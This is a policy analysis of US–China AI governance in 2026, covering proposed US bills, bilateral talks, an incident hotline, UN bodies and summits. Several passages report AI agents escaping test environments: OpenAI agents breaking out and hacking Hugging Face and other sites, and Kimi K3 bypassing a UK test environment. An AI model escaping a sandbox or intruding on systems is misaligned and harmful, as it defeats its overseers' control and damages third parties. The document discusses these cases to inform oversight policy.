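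These proposals are stronger than what lawmakers were discussing in the summer. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in July, would have required companies to publish information about their models, plan for severe risks, report incidents and accept independent review (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). The package it came from would also have overridden, for three years, state laws on how developers build models. A Senate draft would have allowed the government to block models and included a similar override (Stan, 2026, *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*). None of the three current proposals overrides stronger state laws.

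Under another July bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, some developers would have to keep a working means of switching off their systems (Benedetto and Lewis, 2026, *How GCs Can Assess The Risks Of Emerging AI Laws*). Developers could comply while building at any speed, since they would only have to keep control of what they build.

Democrats won both chambers in November's midterm elections and will take over in January. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, estimate majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House but well short of the two-thirds in each chamber needed to override a presidential veto. Crowell & Moring (2026), in *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress*, sees openings for bipartisan legislation but considers its scope and timing uncertain under divided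 government. Trump's view of domestic guardrails, which changed several times in the autumn, will therefore matter a great deal.

### Does either country bind development itself?

Neither country has a binding national rule that caps the size of a training run, the capability of a model or the rate of improvement. China regulates some training inputs, and the United States increasingly reviews the resulting models.

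The most detailed American proposal to go further is in Amodei's November essay. InfoCom reports that it would extend risk assessments to models that companies train and use internally. Government agencies or licensed outsiders would carry out mandatory tests, and the law would also cover embedded evaluators. Two further rules would be development limits:

- A developer would wait 60 to 90 days before using a more capable model to help improve future models.
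- The government could block the training or use of a model whose capabilities had passed certain thresholds without matching progress in safeguards.

Even so, Amodei still calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable".

Some American politicians want stricter limits. Crowell & Moring report that a proposed ban on superintelligence has some support from both parties, and that William Lawrence, a newly elected representative, has called for a pause on AI development. Voters have also passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres. Most of the public anger is about electricity, water and local disruption, but enough local restrictions could slow the growth of compute even without a national decision. But companies can often build elsewhere, so the effect on frontier models may be small.

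The lack of domestic limits on development makes an international limit harder to negotiate. Each government could offer to share or align tests it already runs, but it would have to create a development limit before it could offer one. AI Futures Project suggests that the United States adopt rules at home first and then try to extend them abroad. It argues partly that American restraint would slow China too, because Chinese companies would have weaker American models to draw on.

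### Is governance without development limits empty?

Some critics argue that governance does little if companies may still build whatever they like. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi supports mandatory testing but notes that the major laboratories already test their models before release. Requiring these tests by law changes little unless a bad result has consequences. thezvi also thinks a determined company could probably game any rules for risk reports, and says that Anthropic has written one safety document to satisfy California law and kept another for its real policy. Even the evaluators embedded in companies have had less access than employees, partly because the companies want to protect their intellectual property.

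The Hugging Face incident supports the critics. The models broke out during a test, so a rule requiring testing before release would not have prevented the attack. Chinese models can present the same problem. The Straits Times reports that Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a test environment run by the UK AI Security Institute in August. Rules on release come too late if the main danger arises while developers are building and testing a model.

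But many of the dangers come from people using finished models. A ban on AI help with biological weapons, backed by tests of whether models refuse such requests, could reduce that danger at any speed of development. If an AI agent escaped in one country, a warning could give the other time to protect its networks. These measures address harms that a slowdown would only postpone.

Governments would also need some of this work before they could set a sensible development limit. A rule that stops training above a certain capability level would be unenforceable without a reliable way to measure capability. Elham Tabassi of the Brookings Institution told the Associated Press, in a report carried by The Times of Israel, that developing "scientifically valid" tests is crucial and that regulation will have less power without them. Testing alone, however, may be too weak to prevent a loss of control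 inside a laboratory.

### Does a testing rule also slow development?

The opposite objection is that governance and development limits cannot be separated, because a rule that can block a release also slows the developer down. Altman makes this point, writing that pacing does not mean stopping, but that progress should be slower than it could be and that "interventions like safety cases and monitoring have significant costs". A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough to use.

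Recent delays suggest that safety measures can slow AI development. The Indian Express' *Anthropic’s Dario Amodei calls for slower AI race* reports that OpenAI paused training of its GPT-6 Astra model for just over two weeks, and that in September its largest planned training run was still on hold while the company added guardrails. Anthropic has moved the start of training for its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, to improve security and alignment. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that the only evidence for this delay comes from Anthropic's own documents. But it notes that Anthropic warned investors in its stock market filing that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors", and a company has legal reasons not to invent such a statement.

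So safety rules can slow development even when that is not their purpose. But they differ from development limits in what a company may do while it waits. Under a rule that covers only release, a developer whose model fails a test can't sell it, but can keep training and can use the model internally to help build the next one. Amodei's proposed wait of 60 to 90 days would prohibit that internal use. Amodei says pacing does not mean halting training or technical progress, but the wait would deliberately restrict one of the fastest ways to build a better model.

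A long block on release could have a similar effect by reducing developers' revenue. Zhao notes that AI companies may postpone or scale back training when they cannot afford the compute. A developer that cannot sell its newest model has less to spend on the next one. If the authorities set a test that no model could pass, they would in effect have paused releases.

This overlap might make mandatory testing easier to negotiate. Trump has said he does not mind some guardrails, and Chinese regulators already require some checks before launch. Both governments could agree to test models before release and still truthfully say they had not agreed to a slowdown. How much either government lost by testing would depend on how strict the other was. If American testers held models back for three months and Chinese testers approved everything in a week, only the United States would have slowed down.

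## What have the two governments agreed with each other so far?

By early December 2026, the two governments had agreed to hold talks on AI and to set up a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents. In 2024 they declared that humans must control the decision to use nuclear weapons. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that Trump and Xi have since agreed to keep humans involved in other military decisions too, but no written statement contains that commitment. The two governments have not agreed on testing before release, or on anything else that could delay a model.

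None of these commitments is legally binding, and none limits development. They differ in how clearly the governments have defined them and in how far each side could verify the other's compliance.

| Commitment | Who has put it in writing | What remains undefined | What the other side could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons (Lima, November 2024) | Both governments | The role of AI in early warning and targeting | Almost nothing, because launch procedures are secret |
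| Government talks on AI (Beijing, May 2026, and Washington, September 2026) | Both governments, since September | The agenda, and any result the talks should produce | Whether the meetings happen |
| Incident channel (Washington, September 2026) | Both governments | What counts as an incident, who answers, and how soon a warning must come | Whether the line works, but not whether the other side reports everything |
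| Humans involved in military decisions (Shenzhen, November 2026) | Neither government | Which decisions, and how much involvement | Almost nothing |

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

American and Chinese officials held their first government talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed to them in San Francisco six months earlier. Pakistan Today's *China, US engage in in-depth, professional and constructive exchanges on AI* (2024) lists who took part. Yang Tao, head of the Foreign Ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese team. Seth Center of the State Department and Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council led the American one. China also sent officials from its science ministry, internet regulator and economic planning agency.

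Each side explained how it saw the risks and what it was doing about them. China argued for the UN as the main channel for global governance and objected to American restrictions on its AI industry. The Chinese account of the meeting mentions no agreed measures and no date for a second round.

Sun (2026), in *How China and the U.S. Can Expand Artificial Intelligence Cooperation*, credits the Geneva talks with making AI a standing item in talks between the two governments. That is generous, because there was no second round. Another Tsinghua scholar, Xiao Qian (2026), notes in *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* that the two countries then went two years without a formal dialogue on AI. Experts kept meeting in Track II dialogues, where participants do not officially represent their governments. According to Tsinghua University's *中美人工智能发展、应用与治理* (2026), the university has held 14 rounds with the Brookings Institution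 since October 2019.

The leaders made one commitment after Geneva. Meeting in Lima on 16 November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their published accounts of the meeting.

The Lima commitment is a narrow limit on the use of AI. It covers the decision to launch nuclear weapons but not the software that might interpret radar data or recommend targets beforehand. A president with six minutes to act on a machine's warning would still formally be in control. The United States had already adopted a similar rule for itself in 2022, so it gave up very little. Neither side can inspect the other's launch procedures. Still, it is the only rule on a particular use of AI that both governments have published.

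### The restart in 2026

Trump visited Beijing for a summit from 13 to 15 May 2026. Fudan University's *Prospects for the AI agenda at the 2026 China-US summit in Beijing* (2026) asked whether the summit could move from a "procedural breakthrough" to practical cooperation. The summit produced only an agreement to talk. According to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026), Guo announced on 19 May that the two leaders had agreed to a dialogue on AI between their governments. He didn't give a date or an agenda.

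AI was a minor part of the results Washington publicised from Trump's visit to China. The White House issued its list on 17 May. Hindustan Times' *White House fact sheet on Trump's China visit cites Iran agreement* summarises the list at length, including new boards for trade and investment, 200 Boeing aircraft and at least $17 billion a year in farm purchases, but does not mention AI.

Officials then took four months to arrange a meeting. In July, the Washington Examiner's *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that the talks would come before Xi's visit to Washington and would be the first on AI under Trump. They took place in New York on 20 September, as part of the eighth round of wider trade negotiations. Bessent and He Lifeng, China's vice premier for economic affairs, led the talks, according to *中美人工智慧對話 登場*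 in the Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News.

China's Commerce Ministry called the New York meeting the "first dialogue" on AI under the trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). The two governments had discussed AI before, but this meeting moved the subject from diplomats to economic officials. Much of the preparation for the summit also took place there. Berkowitz reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) that Bessent concentrated on creating the incident channel, and United Daily News reports that the two teams agreed on it in New York.

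### The two versions of the Washington agreement

Xi was in the United States from 23 to 25 September. The two governments each published their own list of results but did not sign a joint text on AI. The White House published the American list as *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026), and The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026) quotes the American list's passage on AI. China Central Television's *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026) carries the full Chinese list.

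| | American version | Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Name of the talks | US–China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China–US AI dialogue |
| Status of the talks | The two countries "established" them | The two sides agreed to establish them |
| Subject | Risks and benefits of SI | Risks and benefits of AI |
| Next meeting | "By November 2026" | In November 2026 |
| Incident channel | Agreed to establish a bilateral channel for SI incidents | Agreed to establish a channel for AI incidents |

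Apart from the name, the two versions match almost phrase for phrase, so the negotiators had probably agreed on the wording. Both are extremely short. Neither defines an incident or explains what a government must do when one happens. They also don't mention model testing, the size of training runs or the speed of development. AI is the seventh of eight points in the Chinese list, between a pair of pandas for the Atlanta zoo and a joint crackdown on drug traffickers.

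The White House also announced that both countries had agreed to use the term "super intelligence". China has not confirmed this. Mint's *US-China AI hotline?* quotes the Chinese Foreign Ministry as saying only that China "respects the US side's wording", and Chinese officials still say "AI". The disagreement is harmless for now, but it could cause trouble in a more detailed agreement. "Superintelligence" usually has a much narrower meaning than "AI", so a government that wanted to hide an accident with an ordinary AI agent could claim that no "SI incident" had occurred.

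Trump weakened the agreement as soon as Xi had left. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, he told reporters that the United States was at least a year ahead and that he was "not looking to open it up" to China. That is a problem for the dialogue, because a government that won't share information such as warnings and testing methods has little to contribute to a meeting on AI risks.

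Chinese commentary was warmer. In HK01's *華盛頓會晤勾勒中美人工智能共處新輪廓*, Li Yan (2026) described the AI race as a prisoner's dilemma in which nobody will pause alone. Li directs research on technology and cybersecurity at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations, a state think tank. Li writes that the two countries would set an example for the world if they could find a way to control the pace of development together while balancing development and safety. Guo avoided that subject twice in September. Li does not speak for the government, and the essay's practical suggestions, a system for incident warnings and red lines for highly dangerous behaviour, are milder. But the essay shows that a researcher at a state institute can raise joint control of the pace in public.

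### Is the incident channel working?

The channel was not ready in mid-November, and neither government is known to have opened it since. *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, published in The Straits Times just before the Shenzhen summit, reported that Trump and Xi were still trying to bring the idea "closer to fruition". Stephen Wu, an investment fund founder quoted in the article, asked who would be at each end and whether "incident" meant a stolen model, an AI-enabled break-in or a market crash.

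Haste may explain some of the gaps. Yuyuan Tantian's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, a commentary from the state media account, cites people close to the Chinese negotiating team. They said that time had been very short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The commentary lists what those issues should include:

- which kinds of model behaviour count as a major risk or a serious loss of control
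- which incidents each side must report, and how quickly
- what information the two sides must share
- what happens to a government that fails to report.

The last item would turn the channel from an offer of help into an obligation. Washington has not publicly agreed to any of the four.

The OpenAI–Hugging Face incident shows why the two countries might want such a line. According to The Straits Times, OpenAI has since acknowledged that its agents also hacked into other websites, including an Australian government data portal. The newspaper quotes the researcher Christopher LaRoche, who asks what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government that was hit might assume the other had ordered an attack, and LaRoche thinks it is unclear how either government would assure the other that it had not.

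A phone line would help with that problem only if officials knew what had happened, and OpenAI was slow to connect the Hugging Face intrusion to its own tests. If the target had been a Chinese power company, Chinese officials might have called Washington before anyone in the US government had heard of the escape, and an honest US official would have had to say "we don't know". To be able to answer, each government needs a rule requiring its own developers to report accidents quickly, such as the one proposed in the FRONTIER Act.

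A government might not believe even a prompt and accurate warning. A country that had launched a cyberattack could use the channel to blame a runaway agent, and the other side would need technical evidence, such as logs from the developer, to check the claim. Those logs could reveal much about how an American or Chinese company builds and tests its models. Before the first emergency, the governments will therefore have to decide how much to disclose, which the published agreement does not address.

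### Bessent's plans for exchanging test methods

On 10 November, Bessent described a broader agenda in a speech to the National Committee on US–China Relations in New York. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports that he expected each side to show the other how it tests advanced models ahead of release and how it makes sure that people stay in charge of the technology. He said the dialogue was meant to guard against shared risks and prevent misunderstandings between the two systems.

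This was the most substantial plan either government had announced. The channel deals with accidents after they happen, whereas shared test methods could help both countries find dangerous abilities beforehand. But Bessent was describing an American expectation, and exchanging methods does not oblige developers to use them or to hold back a model that does badly. The law scholar Gilad Abiri (2026), in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, wants the talks to move on to what developers must do before they release a system. An agreement on that could delay a release, which none of the present commitments can do.

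Bessent also warned against illusions about the differences between the two countries. Kyle Chan of Brookings, quoted in The Straits Times, called an arms control treaty for AI "very, very unlikely for the foreseeable future". But Chan thinks Trump's confidence in the American lead makes him more willing to allow talks. If he is right, a Chinese breakthrough could make Trump less cooperative, even though it would give the two countries more to discuss.

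### Did Trump and Xi agree on military AI in Shenzhen?

Trump and Xi met again on 19 November, during the APEC summit in Shenzhen. The next day Bessent told CNBC that they had reached an understanding on military AI, which he counted among the trip's main achievements. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), a Reuters report, quotes him at length.

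His statements describe more than one rule. He first said that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". He then said that SI should not be autonomous "for major military actions", and later that no major operation should be launched without human involvement. Only the first version would apply to a ship's defensive gun that fires at incoming missiles faster than a sailor could react. The narrower versions might even allow a drone to choose its own targets if a general had ordered the battle.

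"Involved" is also a weak word, because an officer who approves a list of targets every few seconds is involved but may be doing little more than pressing a button. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council says in VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* that the governments need to define which decisions humans must make. Otherwise, he expects commanders under wartime pressure to start relying on the machine's recommendations. Liao adds that China's military wants AI precisely because it speeds up decisions. The same reasoning applies to any armed force that fears its enemy will act first.

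In the Chinese account carried by Global Times (2026), Xi called on both countries to guard against the safety risks of AI and ensure that it "always remains under human control". The account does not mention military decisions, and it presents the remark as Xi's view, not as something the two presidents agreed on. Xi had said almost the same thing at the White House in September. VOA confirms that no written statement released after the talks contains the military understanding.

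The presidents may have agreed and China preferred to keep it private, or Bessent may have described a general conversation about human control as a firmer commitment. China published the nuclear commitment in 2024, so its silence this time is a reason for caution. Treasury secretaries also don't usually announce rules for the armed forces. The Shenzhen understanding is best treated as an American report of a private conversation until a Chinese official or a written text confirms it.

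If the agreement to keep humans in charge of military AI is real, it covers far more than the Lima commitment, since nuclear launches are only a tiny part of what armed forces do. But it would be even harder to check. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how it would work or how anyone would monitor compliance. A drone can look and fly the same whether a person or a program chooses its target, and a software update could quickly switch it from one to the other.

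The two armed forces hold separate talks in which officials could write down such a rule. The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026) reports that defence officials discussed crisis communications in Washington on 2 and 3 November, and that another group met in Shanghai from 18 to 20 November to discuss unsafe encounters between their forces. The two sides are also working on a memorandum on preventing accidents, which they promised in September to sign soon, but differences within the US administration have slowed it. Nothing published about the memorandum mentions AI, but it would be a better place to record the Shenzhen understanding than a television interview.

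### Did the November round take place?

It is unclear whether the November round of talks took place. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that the two sides had formally confirmed a meeting for 27 November and were preparing it through the trade consultations, but this is the only report of that date. On 24 November, the Chinese business publication Caixin still described the round as scheduled for that month, without giving a day. No announcement of a meeting on the 27th, or of any results, has been found.

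The White House's wording may explain part of the confusion. It promised an "exchange" by November, not a formal meeting of negotiators, and in September The Korea Times read this as a likely reference to the leaders' own meeting in Shenzhen. Washington could therefore claim to have kept its promise on 19 November even if Bessent and He never held a separate session. China promised a round of the dialogue itself, which is harder to satisfy with a brief discussion at a summit.

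The missing announcement is a little surprising, because Chinese officials usually publicise such meetings quickly. *China, US hold 1st farm trade talks under Board of Trade* (News, 2026) reports that a new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23 and 24 November, and the Commerce Ministry announced the meeting the next day. The September talks on AI became public within four days. A delay of a week or two would do little harm, but if the governments let the round lapse, they would repeat what happened after Geneva and leave all the open questions about the incident channel unanswered.

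### Why AI is part of the trade talks, and what that risks

Moving AI into the trade negotiations put more senior officials in charge of it. Yang Tao ran a department of the Foreign Ministry, while He Lifeng is a vice premier. Bessent travels with Trump to his meetings with Xi. On 8 October, a Bloomberg reporter asked the Foreign Ministry when the next AI talks would take place and how senior the officials would be. Its spokesperson Mao Ning told the reporter to ask the "competent department", according to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？外交部回应* (2026). The reply suggests that diplomats no longer run the dialogue.

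The trade negotiators also meet often. Their talks had reached an eighth round by September, whereas the Geneva dialogue never had a second. Both countries need the trade talks to continue for reasons unrelated to AI, since the United States wants Chinese rare earths and China wants lower tariffs. Walking out over a disagreement about AI models would therefore hurt either country. Wang Zichen of the Center for China and Globalization, a Beijing think tank, said in ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) that the new emphasis on working-level contacts and crisis management could make the relationship more durable.

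The arrangement has so far survived several disputes. For example, the United States tightened its rules on advanced chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China objected, but the presidents still met and the farm talks went ahead the following week.

The larger danger is that the trade truce, which expires on 10 January 2027, could collapse. VOA's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026) reports that China has suspended its ban on exporting gallium, germanium and other minerals to the United States only until 27 January. On 25 November, two days before the reported date of the AI round, Washington announced plans for a new 20% tariff on Chinese goods, and China reserved the right to respond. If the two countries return to a full trade war, the officials who are supposed to define an AI incident will also be drawing up tariffs and sanctions.

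Those officials could also trade safety cooperation for other things. China could offer to report incidents quickly in return for better chips, or the United States could offer to share its testing methods in return for rare earths. Such a bargain might bring China more fully into the talks, because it has complained about chip restrictions since Geneva. But both countries benefit from early warning of an escaped AI agent, and they would lose that benefit if either withheld warnings to gain leverage over tariffs. Bessent himself mixes safety with competition. In the interview where he announced the military understanding, he called Chinese models "dangerous" and said the best defence against them was for American laboratories to stay ahead.

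Economic officials also lack much of the expertise needed for the dialogue. Bessent and He can agree that a warning line should exist, but people who test models and investigate cyberattacks would have to run it. The Geneva delegations included China's internet regulator and science ministry. It is unclear from the published accounts of the September talks whether those agencies took part, or whether technical experts from either country will have any role in the channel.

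Trump and Xi plan to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami on 14 and 15 December, according to Sky News Arabia (2026). The published plans are about trade, and Reuters expects the leaders to decide on tariff cuts and the future of the truce. An extension would keep the institution that hosts the AI dialogue in place into 2027. For AI itself, the most useful results would be a definition of an incident, the names of the agencies at each end of the channel, and a Chinese text that confirms or corrects Bessent's account of Shenzhen.

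## Can the United Nations, summits or other countries bring both powers into wider agreements?

The United States and China have joined the same wider agreements on AI several times, but only when those agreements were non-binding. Both endorsed the closing statements of two of the four global AI summits held since 2023, and both let the UN General Assembly adopt its main resolutions on AI without a vote. No government text from these forums limits AI development. The United States has since turned against the UN's work on AI, while China has supported it and founded its own international organisation in Shanghai.

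### What the UN has set up

The General Assembly, in which each of the 193 member states has one vote, adopted its first resolution on AI on 21 March 2024. The resolution promoted "safe, secure and trustworthy" AI. The United States led the negotiations, and Britain's deputy ambassador later thanked it for that leadership (Kariuki, in *AI presents significant opportunities to support international peace and security*). China led a second resolution, adopted on 1 July 2024, which promoted help for countries that lack the skills and equipment to use AI. Each power supported the other's resolution. General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations, and neither of these restricted how large or capable a model could become.

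In September 2024 the member states agreed to create two new bodies. Their terms are in the UN General Assembly's *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), adopted without a vote on 26 August 2025:

- The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has 40 experts, at most two of them from any one country, who serve for three years in a personal capacity. They publish one summary report a year, which must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive".
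- The Global Dialogue on AI Governance brings governments, companies and researchers together for up to two days a year. Its two co-chairs write a summary, so governments don't have to negotiate a text.

The panel can therefore warn that capabilities are advancing faster than safeguards, but it is not supposed to tell governments to slow down. Neither body may discuss military AI, so neither can take up the subject of the Lima commitment on nuclear weapons.

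The United States let the AI resolution pass, though it could easily have objected. On the same morning, it demanded a vote on an unrelated resolution about cooperation with a group of former Soviet states and was the only country to vote against it, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*.

### Why Washington turned against the panel

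Four weeks later, the United States took a much harder position. Michael Kratsios, the White House science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. The General Assembly launched the Global Dialogue the next day.

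The United States then tried to stop the panel's appointment. On 12 February 2026 it asked for a recorded vote on the 40 members and lost 117 to 2. Only Paraguay voted with it, while Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Newsday notes that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted with China and Russia. The American delegate called the panel and the Dialogue a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace, human rights and humanitarian aid rather than try to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition.

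Neither body can regulate anything, so Washington must object to more than central control. It may fear that an official UN account of the risks would later become the basis for rules. That fear would be reasonable, because UN Secretary-General António Guterres wants the panel to be AI's counterpart to the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), according to Mint's *'US totally rejects global AI governance'*. The IPCC's reports have shaped decades of climate negotiations.

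Despite the vote, the panel published a preliminary report in the summer, and in September it described the OpenAI–Hugging Face incident in detail. Governments that distrust both Washington and Beijing now have an account of the incident from another source.

### The first Global Dialogue, July 2026

The Dialogue held its first full session in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. It ended with a call for an inclusive and collaborative system of global governance, according to Xinhua's *Global conference calls for building inclusive, beneficial AI governance system* (2026). The Dialogue's mandate allows little more than such a call.

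Organisations and individuals sent in more than 1,500 written submissions before the UN Global Dialogue. Governments were the only group to put capacity-building (help with skills, computing and access) first, while most other groups put safety first (EIN Presswire's *UN Global Dialogue opens with urgent call for safe and inclusive AI* (2026)). Most of the world's governments have no frontier developers to restrain, and many are more worried about being left out. A forum that gives each of them an equal voice is likely to spend more time on sharing AI than on slowing its development.

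China used that week in Geneva much better than the United States did. According to the Chinese news site Guancha, citing the Christian Science Monitor, Washington sent one assistant-secretary-level official from the Commerce Department, although a White House official spoke at a separate meeting the next day. The founder of a Kenyan legal organisation told the Monitor that she had moved her international online meetings from the afternoon, when Americans could join, to the morning to suit China. Semafor's *Token diplomacy* reports that a large Chinese delegation promoted free Chinese models to ministers from Pakistan, Zambia and elsewhere at the AI for Good summit that followed the Dialogue.

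American officials had kept some ties with the UN. During the same week, the UN's telecommunications agency set up a working group to write international standards for trustworthy AI agents. The United States had approved the group's creation but had not joined it.

The second session will take place in New York in May 2027, according to Xinhua, and could produce more. Its co-chairs must consult governments and seek "common understandings" on the priorities for international AI governance. These will feed into a wider UN review of digital policy, at which the General Assembly may also decide whether to continue the panel and the Dialogue.

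### The Security Council hears a case for pacing

The Security Council is the only UN body that can impose binding obligations on every member state, but the United States, China, Russia, Britain and France can each veto its decisions. The Council held its first meeting devoted to the safety risks of increasingly capable AI, including loss of control, on 23 September 2026, according to the Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026).

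France had called the meeting, and its foreign minister, Jean-Noël Barrot, came close to endorsing pacing. According to Xinhua, he said that AI capabilities must develop in step with people's ability to understand, assess and control the risks. Developers could meet that standard by speeding up safety research, but they would have to slow down if the research fell behind.

Kratsios rejected the idea, saying that rapid progress did not justify a pause or new international bodies to restrain the technology, according to dpa-AFX's *China Rejects 'quest For Digital Hegemony'; US Dismisses Global AI Governance*. But The Indian Express' *AI leaders warn UN of security risks as systems grow more powerful* reports that he wanted bodies like the Council to share best practices so that countries could build their own expertise. Treasury Secretary Bessent proposed much the same exchange with China in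 November, so Washington objects more to international authority over AI than to international discussion of it.

China's ambassador, Fu Cong, supported better regulation, emergency response and cross-border cooperation. He also accused "certain major Powers" of seeking "digital hegemony" through monopoly. He did not address the pace of development in his reported remarks. Russia's representative said that each state should decide its own controls on AI. The Russian and American positions make a binding Council resolution on frontier development very unlikely, whatever China decides.

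The outside speakers made more practical proposals, none of which would slow development. Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the scientific panel, asked for a common definition of an AI incident and a shared reporting system. Amodei again proposed a ban on AI-assisted biological weapons, the easiest step in his September essay, and asked for ways for states to evaluate frontier models (Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026)).

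### What did the four summits agree?

Britain started the AI summits in 2023, and no permanent organisation runs them. A host can invite whom it likes and publish a text that only willing countries sign. This makes an agreement easier to produce, but a major power can easily stay out of it.

| Summit | United States | China | Did the text limit development? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Signed | Signed | No |
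| Seoul, May 2024 | Signed | Did not sign | Not for governments, but 16 companies made a conditional promise |
| Paris, February 2025 | Refused | Signed | No |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Signed | Signed | No |

At Bletchley Park, 28 countries, including China, and the European Union signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Context's *Britain's AI Summit* reports that the declaration encouraged developers to be transparent and accountable, and that it mentioned cyberattacks and biotechnology among the dangers. The summit was not meant to produce binding rules. According to the Star Tribune's *Sunak says agreements at UK summit tip the balance*, China did not attend the second day, which Britain had reserved for countries with "shared values". That day, like-minded governments and AI companies agreed, without China, to work together on testing models before release.

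At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and the Chinese developer Zhipu AI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, the only text in the summit series that covered the development of AI models. Each company promised to set thresholds for severe risk and, in the extreme case, not to develop or deploy a model if it could not keep the risk below them. The commitments were voluntary and each company chose its own thresholds, so no government could enforce them. Still, a Chinese company and its American rivals had accepted in writing that some models should not be built. China's government took part in the ministerial meeting at Seoul but did not sign its statement.

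The United States and China reversed positions at the Paris summit. About 60 countries, including China, signed a statement on inclusive and sustainable AI, while the United States and Britain refused. Vice President Vance told the summit that "excessive regulation" could kill the industry.

Both powers endorsed the New Delhi declaration, which relied on voluntary initiatives, along with more than 80 other countries and organisations. Arab News' *Global AI governance at a crossroads* interprets the American position as accepting voluntary coordination. Kratsios, who led the American delegation, repeated in New Delhi that his government rejected global governance, and he criticised the UN Dialogue for its "general atmosphere of fear". He also welcomed the summit's change of name from the AI Safety Summit, as the first was called, to the AI Impact Summit.

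The AI summits' organizers regained both countries' signatures in 2026 by asking for less. The New Delhi summit shows that the Trump administration will sign a multilateral text on AI alongside China, but it does not suggest that the administration would sign one containing obligations.

### China's organisation in Shanghai

China has also promoted its own plans for international AI governance. In October 2023, Xi announced a Global AI Governance Initiative, which called for every country to have an equal right to develop and use AI and for people to keep control of it. China followed with a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025. It also proposed a new international body that month, according to *29 countries sign agreement to establish World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai* (Gokce, 2026).

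On 16 July 2026, China and 28 other countries signed the agreement founding the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). According to a list that cites Xinhua, the members include Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, along with ten African and twelve Asian countries. Pakistan, Kazakhstan, Laos and Indonesia are among the Asian members. None of the founders named in these reports belongs to the G7 group of rich democracies.

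WAICO, an independent intergovernmental organisation based in Shanghai, looks for now more like a development agency than a regulator. Its founding agreement commits it to promoting cooperation and global governance, and to keeping AI beneficial, safe and fair (Xinhua's *29 countries sign agreement on establishing World AI Cooperation Organization* (2026)). The published summaries mention no power to inspect developers, set binding standards or restrict model training. The day after the signing, Xi offered developing countries 5,000 places on AI training courses and seminars (InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026)).

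Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of Xi's 2023 initiative (Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026)). His endorsement was useful to China, which presents WAICO as supporting the UN, though some countries may see it as a competitor to the UN.

The United States has its own group, Pax Silica, which works on AI supply chains. At its summit in June, the State Department official Jacob Helberg presented a Declaration on AI Opportunity and said governments should not approach AI "primarily through the lens of restriction" (IANS's *US rejects global AI governance* (2026)). Each power now has a group that does not include the other, and both groups exist mainly to spread AI.

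### Why does China back the UN but not development limits?

When Chinese diplomats talk about AI governance at the UN, they mostly mean access to AI. China asked the scientific panel to make capacity-building a "core issue". *China calls for inclusive AI development, rejects pressure to choose sides* (Zhang, 2026) reports that China's ambassador, Jia Guide, told the Geneva Dialogue that countries should be free to choose their AI products without pressure to take sides. Fu told the Security Council that AI must not become a "rich people's game". China also leads a UN group on AI capacity-building, which has held four open meetings and three workshops in two years (Xinhua, *China calls for equitable sharing of AI-driven digital dividends*).

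These aims don't logically conflict with a limit on frontier development, because countries could share today's models while nobody built much stronger ones. But China's case against the United States rests on a right to develop. In July, Xi objected to stretching national security in AI, by which he meant measures such as American chip controls. China has told 28 partners that nobody should hold back their technology, so it would find it awkward to propose holding back its own, and even harder to accept an American proposal to do so.

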